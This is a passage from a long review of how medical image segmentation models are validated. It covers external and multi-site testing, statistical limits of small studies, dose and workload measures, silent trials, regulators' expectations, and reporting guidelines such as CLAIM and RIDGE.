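|---|---|---|---|
| Kutlu and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.37 ± 0.33 | 118 patients from seven institutions |
| *Prostate MR image segmentation using a multi-stage network approach* | 0.80 ± 0.18 | 0.73 ± 0.33 | 100 patients from a public collection |
| Pan and colleagues (T2-weighted MRI) | 0.90 ± 0.06 | 0.89 | Seven centres, each held out in turn |
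| *EffiSegNet* | 0.89 ± 0.06 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | Photographs from two centres |

The external standard deviation for the liver study comes from its published confidence interval, 0.305 to 0.424. The standard deviation is large because the model missed the tumour completely in 29% of patients.

The best entries in past LiTS competitions, which had trained on LiTS scans, scored between 0.67 and 0.74 on LiTS test patients. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the mismatch between training and test patients rather than from the difficulty of the LiTS patients.

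Changing the network design did not help. Kutlu and colleagues trained three very different designs, and all three did badly on largely the same patients. The design that scored highest internally was no better on LiTS than the runner-up. Averaging the predictions of several designs was no better than using the best single design.

The paper reports 15 patients from 3D-IRCADb as a second external cohort, with an average of 0.26 and an interval from 0.12 to 0.43. LiTS contains all the 3D-IRCADb scans (discussed in the previous section), so these 15 patients are almost certainly among the 118. The study therefore probably has only one external cohort, though this does not affect the comparison with the training hospital.

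In the prostate study, the average score fell by 7.5 points, which the paper calls a moderate decline, but the standard deviation nearly doubled. If 17% of the external patients had scored 0 and everyone else 0.88, the average and standard deviation would be almost exactly the published ones. The real scores surely don't fall into two such exact groups, but a spread this wide means that the model did very badly on some patients. The average Hausdorff distance improved from 4.8 to 3.9 mm, but complete failures could be missing from that average, because the distance is undefined when a model marks nothing.

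Accuracy did hold in the pancreas study, where scores on held-out centres were within half a point of the internal scores for both types of MRI scan. Each model had trained on six centres, and the pancreas is an organ everyone has, whereas a tumour can be almost any size and shape. A general-purpose model not trained on these scans scored only 76 and 60 on the two scan types, though it also had a different design and purpose.

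*EffiSegNet* also kept nearly the same Dice score, but its errors changed. The share of the model's marked pixels that belonged to the lesion fell from 0.89 to 0.83, while the share of the lesion that it found rose from 0.89 to 0.93. The model drew larger outlines relative to the experts', and the two changes nearly cancelled out in the Dice score.

Smaller external tests have also gone well. *Automatic segmentation and PI-RADS grading of prostate cancer for biparametric MRI* reports a Dice score of 0.90 on 50 patients from several outside centres, about 0.02 below the local result. *Automated Deep Learning–based Segmentation of the Dentate Nucleus* reports Dice scores for this small structure deep in the brain of 0.86 on the left side and 0.84 on the right, using 21 images from three sites.

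### Forty-one models at 32 institutions

The Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge tested brain tumour models on a much larger scale. The organisers sent the models to the hospitals, so hospitals could take part without releasing patient data. Zenk and colleagues report results for 41 models and 2,625 patients at 32 institutions on six continents. The models had been trained on 1,251 patients from 23 sites, and 24 of the 32 test institutions had contributed no training data.

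The top-ranked model's median Dice score was above 0.9 at most institutions, compared with about 0.83 between experts outlining the same tumours. But many models did noticeably worse at several institutions, and the best models' scores varied less between models than between institutions. A hospital would therefore learn more from how a good model performs on patients like its own than from which good model ranked first.

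The model also failed on individual cases from institutions that had supplied training data. For example, it missed small tumours separate from the main one, or marked changes caused by another disease as tumour. The team had too little information about scanners and patients to explain most of the differences between institutions.

The scores may be somewhat too high. The 24 new institutions were asked to produce their reference outlines by correcting the output of existing models, which had been trained on the same public data as the competing models. Reference outlines made this way can favour models that make similar errors.

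Errors in the reference outlines could also have lowered the models' scores. When the team sorted patients by their agreement with an earlier winning model, the lowest fifth contained 54% of the major annotation errors. The team excluded the errors it found but could inspect outlines from only half of the institutions. A very low score at a new hospital is therefore a reason to check the reference outline as well as the model's.

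These results are encouraging for models trained on more than a thousand patients from many hospitals, but they provide little evidence about how a model trained on 30 patients from one hospital would perform elsewhere. Zenk and colleagues conclude that, even with the larger training sets, current algorithms may not be robust enough for widespread use without adaptation to each institution.

### Do externally validated studies report lower scores?

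*Automated brain tumor identification using magnetic resonance imaging* (Kouli, Hassane and colleagues, 2022) combined 46 segmentation studies, 19 of which had external validation. The pooled Dice score for the whole tumour was 0.84 across all the studies and 0.85 across those 19. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) also found slightly higher scores in externally validated studies, with an average of 0.905 for 20 of these studies and 0.887 for 41 others.

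Both reviews compare different models from different teams, so they don't show how one model's accuracy changes at a new hospital. It is therefore only mildly reassuring that externally validated studies don't report worse results. Suppose every model loses 5 points at a new hospital, and only teams whose models are 5 points better than average attempt an external test. Studies with and without external validation would then report the same scores.

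The 2022 review provides some evidence of such a difference between teams. About half of its deep learning studies had external validation, compared with a sixth of those that used older methods. For the tumour core, the pooled score was 0.76 in externally validated studies and 0.72 overall. Among deep learning studies alone, it was 0.80 both in externally validated studies and overall. The apparent advantage of the externally validated studies therefore came largely from their more modern methods.

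Many of the external tests were probably also easy. Most of those in the 2026 review used another public dataset, and editions of the same benchmark can share hospitals, image processing and rules for drawing outlines. Teams may also have left poor external results out of their papers.

Comparisons within studies are more informative. *Deep learning for MRI-based acute and subacute ischaemic stroke lesion segmentation* found that five of seven studies had a lower Dice score on external patients than on their own test set. This suggests that accuracy falls on external patients, but seven studies are too few to be sure, because five or more would show a fall 23% of the time even if rises and falls were equally likely.

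### The number of hospitals is a sample size of its own

Testing a model on forty patients from one outside hospital can show how it performs at that hospital, but not how much hospitals differ, just as repeated scans of one patient cannot show how much patients differ.

Let τ be the standard deviation of the true average score between hospitals, and σ the standard deviation between patients within a hospital. If a study tests m patients at each of s hospitals, the variance of its overall average is

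τ²/s + σ²/(s × m)

Adding patients at each hospital shrinks only the second term. Suppose σ is 12 Dice points, as in earlier examples, and τ is 4. The value of τ is a guess, but it is close to the standard deviation of 3.7 points that the 2026 brain tumour review estimated between the true scores of different studies. Those studies differ in their models as well as their hospitals. The table shows the 95% interval for the average over all hospitals.

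| Hospitals tested | 40 patients in total | 400 patients in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±8.7 | ±7.9 |
| 4 | ±5.4 | ±4.1 |
| 10 | ±4.5 | ±2.7 |

The usual formula, which doesn't account for differences between hospitals, gives an interval of ±3.7 points for 40 patients and ±1.2 for 400. If all 400 patients come from one hospital, the correct interval is more than six times as wide as the formula gives. Four patients from each of ten hospitals give a better estimate of accuracy at hospitals in general than 400 patients from one.

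Real studies have to estimate τ, which adds uncertainty. With four hospitals, the t multiplier for four averages is 3.18 instead of 1.96, which widens the interval for 40 patients from ±5.4 to ±8.8. With one hospital, researchers can calculate the interval only by taking τ from other research.

Estimates of τ from a few hospitals are also unreliable. Even if each hospital's average is known precisely and the averages follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for τ with three hospitals runs from about half to six times the observed value. With ten hospitals, it runs from 0.7 to 1.8 times the observed value.

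A doctor usually wants to know about one hospital rather than the average over all of them. If τ is 4, the true averages of individual hospitals extend about 8 points either side of the overall mean, however many patients a study includes. Meta-analyses report this kind of spread as a prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result should fall. In the 2026 brain tumour review, the confidence interval for the pooled mean was 0.85 to 0.89, but the prediction interval was 0.79 to 0.95.

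All these calculations treat the tested hospitals as a random sample. But the tested hospitals are often research centres with good scanners and staff who have time to draw outlines, so accuracy may vary more among ordinary hospitals than the calculations indicate.

### Leaving out one hospital at a time

Teams with data from several hospitals can use leave-one-site-out testing, as the pancreas study did. They train a model on data from all the hospitals except one, test it on the one left out, and repeat until each hospital has been left out once. Without requiring more data, this estimates accuracy at a hospital that wasn't used in training, whereas ordinary cross-validation on pooled data estimates accuracy for new patients at the hospitals that were.

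Segmentation models can score much lower at a hospital left out of training than at one that contributed training patients. *Deep EM with Hierarchical Latent Label Modelling for Multi-Site Prostate Lesion Segmentation* (2026) used scans from three sites. Models trained on patients from all three had Dice scores of about 27 to 40 points. Standard methods scored substantially lower when the test site was left out of training. The paper attributes much of the drop to differences in how the sites outline lesions, because a method that allows for each site's outlining errors lost less accuracy. This evidence is indirect because the scans also differed between sites.

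Leaving out a hospital also changes the amount of training data. In *A Multi-Center Dataset and Benchmark for SYNTAX Segmentation of Coronary Angiograms* (2026), accuracy visibly dropped when one centre was left out, but the paper does not attribute the drop to that centre because the training set size also varied between rounds. Training on the same number of patients in every round can reduce this problem. Another centre in that study had only 11 images, too few for a reliable score of its own.

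Each hospital gives one result, so a study with three sites has three. As in ordinary cross-validation, these results are not independent. Collaborating hospitals may also have agreed on scanning protocols or rules for drawing outlines, which would make each one an easier test than a hospital outside the collaboration.

A network trained on images from several hospitals can still do poorly on images from another. *Enhancing liver fibrosis measurement* describes networks that outline scar tissue in microscope images. One network, trained on three patient cohorts, scored between 0.77 and 0.86 on images from those cohorts but 0.59 on images from a fourth. A second network scored higher than the first on all three training cohorts but lower on the fourth, at 0.56.

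### How often do researchers test elsewhere?

The best recent figures come from the 2026 review of brain tumour research. Of its 213 studies, published between 2018 and March 2026, 40 (18.8%) had external validation, 166 had only internal validation, and 7 did not specify the type. Many of the studies were about classification. Of the 61 that reported a Dice score, 20 had external validation.

Kouli and colleagues found external validation in 30% of studies published between 2000 and May 2021. The lower figure in the newer review suggests that external validation has not become routine. It does not establish a decline, because the two reviews included different kinds of study and may have counted external tests differently.

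*Salivary glands auto-segmentation in head and neck radiotherapy* reports that independent external validation is limited and that many models were developed and tested at a single institution. Kutlu and colleagues cite a review of 22 studies that used imaging to make predictions about liver cancer, only two of which had an external cohort.

### Should external validation be mandatory?

Fahad and colleagues, whose review covers 24 studies mostly about diagnosis, write that external testing "should be mandatory before clinical claims". *MS-DKC* (2026), which proposes a way to document segmentation datasets, instead requires external validation when the data suggest a risk of distribution shift, for example because the scanners vary or the model will be used at other hospitals.

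The case for requiring external tests is that internal results predict external ones poorly, as the liver study shows. External tests can also reveal mistakes that internal tests miss, such as having the same patients in the training and test data, because patients from an unrelated hospital are unlikely to be in the training data. And if external tests are optional, authors can leave out the disappointing ones.

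Requiring an external test set could, however, encourage teams to add a token one that proves very little. *Radiologist-guided multimodal fusion network for differentiating parotid tumors on 3D non-contrast CT* reports a median Dice score of 0.83 in 347 internal patients and 0.81 in 20 external ones, and describes this as robust generalization. Although the medians are close, poor outlines were probably more common among the external patients. About 8% of the internal patients scored below 0.70, whereas a quarter of the external patients scored below about 0.68. If the true share of poor outlines were still 8%, a sample of 20 patients would include five or more only about 2% of the time.

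An external test set can also be easier than the internal one. In *Deep learning for automated segmentation of central cartilage tumors on MRI*, the Dice score rose from 0.75 on internal patients to 0.83 at a second centre. The second centre's test set had only one slice per patient, always one containing tumour, so the model could not wrongly mark tumour in the rest of the scan.

Even a large, careful test at one outside hospital can miss a serious loss of accuracy at others. Zenk and colleagues name four of their 32 institutions as examples of reduced accuracy. If one hospital in eight has reduced accuracy, a study with one external hospital has a 12.5% chance of including such a hospital. The chance is about 50% with five external hospitals, and reaching 95% takes more than 20.

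A hospital deciding whether to use a model can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing the model on its own patients. With σ at 12 and τ at 4, a local test on 40 patients measures the hospital's average to within about ±4 points. A published test on 40 patients at one other hospital predicts that average only to within about ±12 points, because the two hospitals may differ from the overall average in opposite directions.

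Local testing cannot replace external validation in a paper, though. A team that claims its model works for patients in general needs evidence from several outside hospitals, and a hospital needs some reason to consider the model before it asks its experts to outline 40 scans. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends reporting external results by site, scanner and lesion size, including the worst-performing group, rather than only as one average. A hospital can then look for the results most relevant to its own scanners and patients. The paper also recommends leaving the external hospitals' data untouched until the method is final.

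Small hospitals may not have enough patients or expert time to carry out a local test. A hospital that does carry one out may have to repeat it after buying a new scanner or starting to treat different patients, because the earlier result may no longer apply.

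## What must be shown beyond accuracy before clinical use?

A radiotherapy department needs a segmentation model that leads to correct doses, makes very few gross errors and reduces work for staff. A study can report a high average Dice score, even at several hospitals, without testing any of these, so the model may still be of little use to those hospitals.

### What a high average can hide

If a patient has one tumour of 10,000 voxels and another of 100, a model that outlines the large tumour perfectly and misses the small one gets a Dice score of 2 × 10,000 / (10,100 + 10,000), or 0.995. Despite this score, a treatment plan based on the outline would leave the small tumour untreated.

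Scoring each lesion separately reveals such misses. Varian, a maker of radiotherapy equipment, did this for software for outlining tumours that have spread to the brain. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's clearance file (FDA, 2026), the software had an average Dice score of 0.74 per lesion in 60 patients and a sensitivity of 92.5%, so it missed about one lesion in 13.

An average score can also hide a patient for whom the model failed badly. *Artificial intelligence in image-guided cervical interventional radiotherapy* (Lancellotta, Rovirosa and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for outlining cervical tumours on MRI with a median Dice score of 0.83, but its scores for individual patients ranged from 0.13 to 0.93. The model was less accurate for tumours smaller than 40 mm and for tumours containing dead tissue, which a doctor could not tell from the median alone.

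An "average" Dice score can be calculated in more than one way. Suppose a model scores 0.95 on a patient with a 10,000-voxel tumour and 0 on a patient with a 100-voxel tumour. The mean of the two scores is 0.475, but pooling both patients' voxels and calculating a single score gives about 0.945. *When voxels are not equal* (2026) compared three ways of combining Dice scores on 283 kidney scans and found differences of up to 0.25 for some structures.

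### How closely do experts agree?

Disagreement between experts limits how high a model can score, and the limit depends on the structure. *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software* includes a study in which 12 specialists from nine countries outlined organs in 10 children with kidney tumours. Their hand-drawn outlines had an average Dice score of 0.96 for the kidney and 0.63 for the pancreas when compared with the specialists' consensus. A model that scored 0.80 on both organs would be much worse than these specialists on the kidney but better than most of them on the pancreas.

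Scores also vary between organs in adults. In *Time efficiency, geometric accuracy, and clinical impact of AI-assisted contouring*, Søbstad, Sulen and colleagues (2025) asked 11 dosimetrists (radiotherapy planning staff) to outline organs in 20 patients with head and neck cancer. Their average score against a peer-reviewed reference was 0.93 for the lower jaw, but mostly between 0.6 and 0.7 for the thin muscles around the throat.

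Experts don't fully agree with each other or with their own earlier outlines. In *Multicenter Validation of Foundation Model Adaptation for Automated Pancreatic Tumor Delineation*, two radiologists outlined the same 30 pancreatic tumours, and their outlines had an average Dice score of 0.74. One of them outlined 30 tumours a second time after three weeks and scored 0.84 against the first attempt. If a model scored 0.95 against one radiologist on this task, a reader should suspect leakage, or a reference standard that the radiologist made by correcting the model's output.

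A fair comparison between a model and experts takes four steps:

1. Several experts independently outline the same test patients.
2. The researchers calculate the Dice score between each pair of experts.
3. They score the model against each expert separately.
4. They compare the two sets of scores patient by patient, with a confidence interval for the difference.

*Benchmarking Deep Learning for NSCLC PET/CT Segmentation* gives most of these figures for lung tumours. Agreement among the three experts averaged 80.2 points, and the model's agreement with the individual experts averaged 81.8. The model scored 83.4 against the experts' consensus, but comparing that figure with 80.2 would overstate the model's performance. A consensus is a compromise between the experts, so most outlines agree better with it than with any one expert's outline.

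If a model agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other, its errors are about as large as one expert's, assuming all the errors are independent. Suppose each expert's boundary differs from the true one by a random error with variance v, and the model's by a random error with variance e. The gap between two experts then has variance 2v, and the gap between the model and an expert has variance v + e. These are equal when e = v.

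In practice the errors are not fully independent, because experts from one hospital share habits and a model trained on their outlines will learn those habits too. Errors of the same average size can also differ in kind. For example, a model may occasionally outline the wrong organ, which an expert will rarely do.

Closer agreement doesn't always mean greater accuracy. When the 12 specialists corrected AI outlines instead of drawing their own, their agreement score for the pancreas rose from 0.63 to 0.78. Some of this may be a real improvement, but agreement also rises if everyone leaves the same mistake uncorrected. In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025) point out this tendency to trust the software, known as automation bias. Only one of the 25 studies in the review of expert variability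 explicitly tested for it.

### What do 30 patients without a failure prove?

Authors of small studies sometimes report that their model had no gross failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n patients is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the p for which this probability is 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is approximately

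3/n

This is called the rule of three. The table compares it with the exact limit, and the last column applies the exact limit to a department that treats 500 patients a year.

| Test patients, no failures | Rule of three | Exact upper limit | Failures a year at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% | 129 |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 48 |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% | 24 |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% | 15 |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% | 5 |

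A team that saw no failures in 30 patients can't rule out a failure rate of almost one in ten. The true rate may be far lower, but the study can't show that. Even if the model fails in 2% of patients, a study of 30 has a 55% chance of seeing no failures. One failure in 30 raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 15%. To support a claim that the rate is below 1%, a team needs 299 patients without a failure.

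These limits apply only to patients like those in the test. They also depend on what counts as a failure, which could be a missed lesion, an outline on the wrong organ, or an outline that takes longer to correct than to redraw. The team should define failure before looking at the results, because if it decides afterwards which bad outlines count, it can almost always report zero failures.

Human review lowers the risk to patients. If a model fails in 5% of patients and the reviewer catches 95% of the failures, uncaught failures affect 0.25% of patients. But a study that tested only the model didn't measure how many failures reviewers catch, and reviewers may overlook plausible errors far more often than absurd ones. A claim that the model is safe under supervision therefore also needs evidence that reviewers reliably catch its errors.

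### From outlines to volume and dose

Doctors usually use an outline to calculate something, such as a tumour's volume, and the Dice score doesn't determine how wrong that calculation will be. If a model misses a tenth of a tumour and includes the same amount of healthy tissue, its Dice score is 0.90 and the volume is exactly right. With the same score, the volume is 18% too small if the model's outline lies entirely inside the expert's, and 22% too large if the model's outline completely encloses the expert's.

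Whether a volume error matters depends on how the measurement will be used. A model that always measures tumours 18% too small will still measure their percentage growth correctly, but one whose error changes from scan to scan may show growth where there is none. *Artificial intelligence for ophthalmic vessel segmentation* therefore recommends checking that a measured change is larger than the variation between repeated measurements.

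In radiotherapy, the main derived quantity is dose, measured in grays (Gy). Søbstad and colleagues made a treatment plan for each of their 20 patients from the reference outlines, typically prescribing 66 to 68 Gy to the tumour. They then calculated the dose inside each alternative outline. For the brainstem, the maximum dose differed from the reference by an average of 3.0 Gy with uncorrected AI outlines, 2.7 Gy with corrected ones and 2.5 Gy with hand-drawn ones. The standard deviations were about as large as the averages or larger, so some patients had differences much larger than the average.

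This design measures how far an outline would mislead someone reading the dose from a finished plan. It does not show what would have happened if the planner had used the AI outline from the start, because the software would then have shaped the dose around the wrong boundary. Researchers can test this only by making a new plan from the AI outlines and calculating the dose it delivers inside the reference outlines.

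A lower Dice score can even accompany a smaller dose error. The same boundary error lowers the Dice score more for a small tumour than for a large one, yet in one MRI study of cervical cancer reviewed by Lancellotta and colleagues, the dose to the tumour differed less between AI and manual outlines for the smallest tumours than for the largest.

Many studies in that review report no significant difference in dose between AI and manual outlines, but in a small study this is weak evidence that the doses are similar. A better approach is to decide in advance how large a difference would be acceptable and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit.

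Differences in individual patients matter too. In one CT study in the review, the dose received by at least 90% of the target differed by an average of 0.42 Gy, with a standard deviation of 1.17 Gy. If the differences are normally distributed, about 95% of patients would have a difference between −1.9 and +2.7 Gy.

### How much time does correction take?

An AI outline saves work only if checking and correcting it is quicker than drawing a new one. Staff in Søbstad and colleagues' study took a median of 55 minutes per patient to outline the organs by hand and 17 minutes to correct the AI outlines. Processing and importing took about 10 more minutes, leaving a saving of 28 minutes. That figure may be somewhat too high, because most of those who corrected the AI outlines had also outlined the same patients by hand.

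*A prospective multicenter trial of deep learning auto-segmentation for organs at risk* (2026) found a similar benefit in a larger group of 500 patients with chest or breast cancer at five centres, where 37 physicians produced the outlines. AI assistance cut the median time from 55 minutes by hand to 10 minutes. The outlines did not get worse, as the average Dice score rose from 0.857 to 0.902.

Correction time is a useful measure because it reflects errors that barely change the Dice score. Removing a stray patch from one slice takes seconds, while moving a boundary slightly on 80 slices may take longer than segmenting the scan from scratch. Reporting the slowest cases alongside the median would show how much work the model's failures cause.

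### Silent trials on live patients

In a silent trial, the model processes new patients' scans as they arrive, but nobody uses its output for treatment. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains that this has an advantage over using old data because it tests the model on the hospital's real mix of patients and scans. A retrospective study may have left out scans with metal implants, incomplete scans and patients with unusual anatomy. A silent trial also reveals practical faults, such as software that rejects a scan or returns its outlines too late.

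Silent trials suit radiotherapy especially well because clinicians already draw outlines for every patient. The hospital can compare the model's outlines with the approved ones for each consecutive patient without extra work for experts. A department that treats 500 patients a year could collect the 299 patients needed for a 1% failure limit in about seven months, provided the model is meant for all of them.

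Published silent trials of segmentation models are hard to find. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes one in a related field. A British hospital service first ran its software without showing the results to clinicians, then reviewed the output and used it to choose the system's settings. The software detects abnormalities without outlining them, so the study supports the use of silent trials but gives no figures for segmentation.

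### Early clinical use

Once clinicians can see the outlines, researchers can measure how often they accept, correct or discard them, and which errors they miss. *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* reports some of these measurements for 626 patients in eight National Health Service radiotherapy departments in England. Staff made no changes to 15.9% of the AI outlines and minor changes to 64.4%. The remaining fifth needed more work, especially in the prostate and the head and neck.

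Outlining took less time, but patients did not start treatment any sooner after their planning scan. According to the evaluation, this was because of how the departments organised their work. For example, if a plan waits three days for a physicist, finishing the outlines 40 minutes earlier won't bring treatment forward.

The software also changed who checked the outlines. Clinical oncologists took part in every review of manual outlines but in only 38% of reviews of AI outlines. This frees the most senior staff for other work and may be safe, but a study in which oncologists caught the model's errors doesn't show that other staff would catch them.

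Some evaluations test outlining together with later steps. The ARCHERY study, led by two London universities, tested software that outlines organs and tumours and also plans the treatment. According to ecancer's *AI tool for radiotherapy can support the global effort*, the motive was that only 10% of people who need radiotherapy in low-income countries receive it, partly because skilled staff are scarce. The study enrolled more than 1,000 patients in India, South Africa, Jordan and Malaysia. HospiMedica's *AI Tool Automates Radiotherapy Planning for Cervical and Prostate Cancer* reports that the plans met a high standard in more than 95% of cervical cancer cases and 85% of prostate cancer cases.

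With over 1,000 patients, ARCHERY can estimate failure rates far more precisely than a study of 30. But its endpoint was the quality of the treatment plan, not tumour control or side effects. A plan could also have fallen short because of the planning step, so the percentages don't measure segmentation alone.

### Comparative trials

Comparing AI-assisted work with earlier manual work can make other changes, such as new staff or easier cases, look like an effect of the software. Randomisation avoids this. An early randomised study from 2014, described in the review of expert variability, tested older software that adapts outlines from a library of previous patients. Trainee doctors either corrected the software's outlines or drew their own for 40 patients with head and neck cancer, and senior doctors then corrected the results. The trainees' outlines of the spinal cord agreed better with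 the version the senior doctors approved when they started from the software's outlines (0.97 against 0.90), but those of the salivary glands in front of the ears did not (0.90 in both groups).

LOCATOR is a newer randomised trial in breast cancer. According to a registry entry republished by Syfrah, it has a target enrolment of 444 patients and compares AI-assisted with fully manual outlining to test whether the quality is comparable and whether oncologists save time.

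Neither trial was designed to find out whether patients live longer or have fewer side effects, which would take many more patients. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 900 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of a side effect from 20% to 15%. Better outlines of one organ would probably reduce the rate by less than that.

Requiring an outcome trial for every contouring tool would be unreasonable. If an oncologist checks each outline, and the doses and failure rate are acceptable, saving time is reason enough to use the software. The case for a trial is much stronger when the output directly changes treatment, for example when a measured tumour volume determines who has surgery.

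### Monitoring after introduction

A model's accuracy can fall after a hospital buys a new scanner or installs a software update. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* recommends monitoring changes in scanners and patients, performance in subgroups, failures and model versions. For segmentation, a department can automatically compare each AI outline with the version the clinician approves. The proportions in the NHS evaluation could serve as a rough baseline, although that evaluation was not a monitoring programme.

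Small numbers also make a rise in failures hard to detect. If a department treats 50 patients a month and the failure rate rises from 2% to 6%, it should expect three failures a month instead of one. But even at the old rate, three or more would occur by chance in about 8% of months. Over six months the expected numbers are 18 and 6, which are much easier to tell apart. A drop in corrections may mean only that staff have started to check less carefully.

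### How far has one field progressed?

Lancellotta and colleagues' review shows how much of this evidence exists for internal radiotherapy of cervical cancer, in which doctors use scans to guide the placement of a radioactive source in or near the tumour. The dose falls steeply with distance from the source, so small errors in an outline can matter. Of the 52 studies reviewed, 25 were on segmentation. Those 25 had roughly 3,000 patients in total, an average of about 120 per study for training and testing combined.

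Reported accuracy was often high. Dice scores were generally between 0.92 and 0.96 for the bladder and ranged from about 0.65 to 0.95 for treatment targets. But the reviewers had concerns about how most of the studies obtained these scores.

| Part of the study | Segmentation studies with concerns | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Patient selection | 20 of 25 (80%) | Past patients from one hospital, limited or selected data |
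| Index test (the AI model under evaluation) | 17 of 25 (68%) | No independent external validation |
| Reference standard | 18 of 25 (72%) | Often outlines by a single expert |

These risk-of-bias ratings mean that the published scores are an unreliable guide to how the models will perform, though a model from a poorly designed study may still work well. Lancellotta and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low for all five uses of AI that they examined, and found few studies that measured side effects, tumour control or other patient outcomes.

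### What regulators expect

Draft guidance that the FDA issued in January 2025 addresses many weaknesses of small studies. It recommends that the labelling of an AI device give a confidence interval with every performance estimate. The test data should generally come from different hospitals than the development data, and developers should have no access to the test data. Under the draft, a single test site is generally inadequate, but at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. When clinicians provide the reference standard, manufacturers should also report how much the clinicians disagree.

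These are recommendations and not legal requirements. A subsequent FDA agenda placed the final version on its B-list of planned guidance.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to show with clinical data that a device is safe and performs as intended, and to keep collecting data once it is in use. For medical AI that needs an outside assessment under the device rules, the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires that test data be relevant and sufficiently representative and that the instructions for use state the system's accuracy. Neither law sets a minimum number of test patients or specifically requires confidence intervals.

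Cleared products have usually been tested on more cases than published research models. Varian tested its software on CT scans of 469 patients and on MRI scans of 153 patients for the pelvis, 81 for organs in the head and 60 for brain metastases. Innolitics' *Auto Segmentation* lists 302 examinations for a General Electric product cleared in 2023. Other FDA records republished by Innolitics show 414 CT and 66 MRI cases for one contouring device and 175 cases for another. All the CT test sets for these four products are several times larger than the median of 25 cases in the journal survey by El Jurdi and colleagues, though the four products are not a representative sample.

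Clearance does not guarantee a high Dice score, however. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 1,376 of 1,430 AI devices reached the US market by the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For CT, Varian required each structure to pass at least two of three tests: a Dice score not meaningfully worse than an existing product's, a surface distance not meaningfully worse than that product's, and an average user rating of at least 3 out of 4. One heart artery had an average Dice score of only 0.28 but still passed the Dice test because the existing product had scored 0.31.

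FDA clearance also does not show that patients benefit. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that manufacturers or researchers had tested only 3 of 1,357 cleared AI devices for effects on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. The 1,357 devices include all kinds of AI device, and many of them, like contouring software, assist a professional who remains responsible for the result.

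Health services can also allow the use of a product before the evidence for it is complete. In Britain, NICE's *Artificial intelligence technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning* permits the NHS to use nine contouring products while researchers gather more evidence, provided a healthcare professional reviews the outlines.

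## What do the reporting guidelines require, and are they followed?

The regulators' expectations described above apply to commercial products. The guidelines for research papers are voluntary and come in three kinds. Reporting checklists set out what a paper should include, such as the number of patients. Risk-of-bias tools help readers judge whether a study's design could have distorted its results. Guidance on metrics helps researchers choose measures that suit their task.

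A well-reported study can still be biased. Suppose a team excludes every scan with a blurred lesion border and reports doing so. This satisfies the checklist item on exclusion criteria, but the average score will be higher than it would be for ordinary patients. *Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Geographic Atrophy Segmentation*, a review of software that outlines areas of dead tissue in the retina, marked down seven studies for how they selected patients. Their exclusions included poor images, unclear lesion borders and lesions outside a set size range.

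A poorly reported study can also be sound. *Are Image-Based Deep Learning Algorithms of Kidney Volume in Polycystic Kidney Disease Ready for Clinical Deployment?* found that studies reported an average of only 64% of the items in the CLAIM imaging checklist. The reviewers still judged the overall risk of bias to be low.

### Which document applies to which study?

CLAIM covers all research on AI in medical imaging. RIDGE is the only widely known checklist written for segmentation. Maleki, Moy and colleagues (2024) published it as a supplement to more general checklists. The table shows where these and six other documents apply.

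| Document | Kind | Type of study |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIM (2024 update) | Reporting checklist | Any study of AI in medical imaging |
| RIDGE | Reporting checklist with some rules on conduct | Segmentation models |
| STARD-AI | Reporting checklist | Accuracy of a diagnosis |
| TRIPOD+AI | Reporting checklist | Models that predict a diagnosis or outcome |
| DECIDE-AI | Reporting checklist | Early use by clinicians on live patients |
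| CONSORT-AI | Reporting checklist | Randomised trials |
| PROBAST+AI | Risk-of-bias tool | Prediction models |
| Metrics Reloaded | Guidance on metrics | Image analysis, including segmentation |

*Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* points out that these documents are not interchangeable, and one project may need several. A team that builds a model to outline tumours would use CLAIM and RIDGE. If it then predicts survival from the tumour volumes, TRIPOD+AI applies to that part. A randomised trial of the model would use CONSORT-AI. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the standard checklist for trials, including the version of the algorithm and an analysis of its errors. Metrics Reloaded recommends metrics based on researchers' answers to questions about their task, such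 as whether the structures are very small.

*Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* (Ochman, Korbaś and colleagues, 2026) assessed 16 guidance documents specific to medical imaging that had appeared by October 2025. RIDGE was the only one devoted to segmentation. MS-DKC, the 2026 proposal mentioned in the section on external validation, describes segmentation datasets rather than whole studies. Ochman and colleagues recommend the CLAIM update as it stands and RIDGE with modifications. They generally rated the documents high for clarity (median 86%) but low for rigor of development (median 35%). CLAIM's current version came from a formal survey in which 72 panel members completed two rounds of voting, whereas Maleki and colleagues based RIDGE on existing guidelines and tried it on published papers.

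### What RIDGE requires of a small study

RIDGE has 46 items, numbered by section of the paper (M for methods, R for results, C for conclusion). Ten of them directly concern small cohorts.

Under item M-4, on sample size, if each patient supplies several images, authors should report the number of patients as well as the size of the training, tuning and test sets. The coronary study, for example, reported that its 4,133 slices came from 16 patients, as this item requires.

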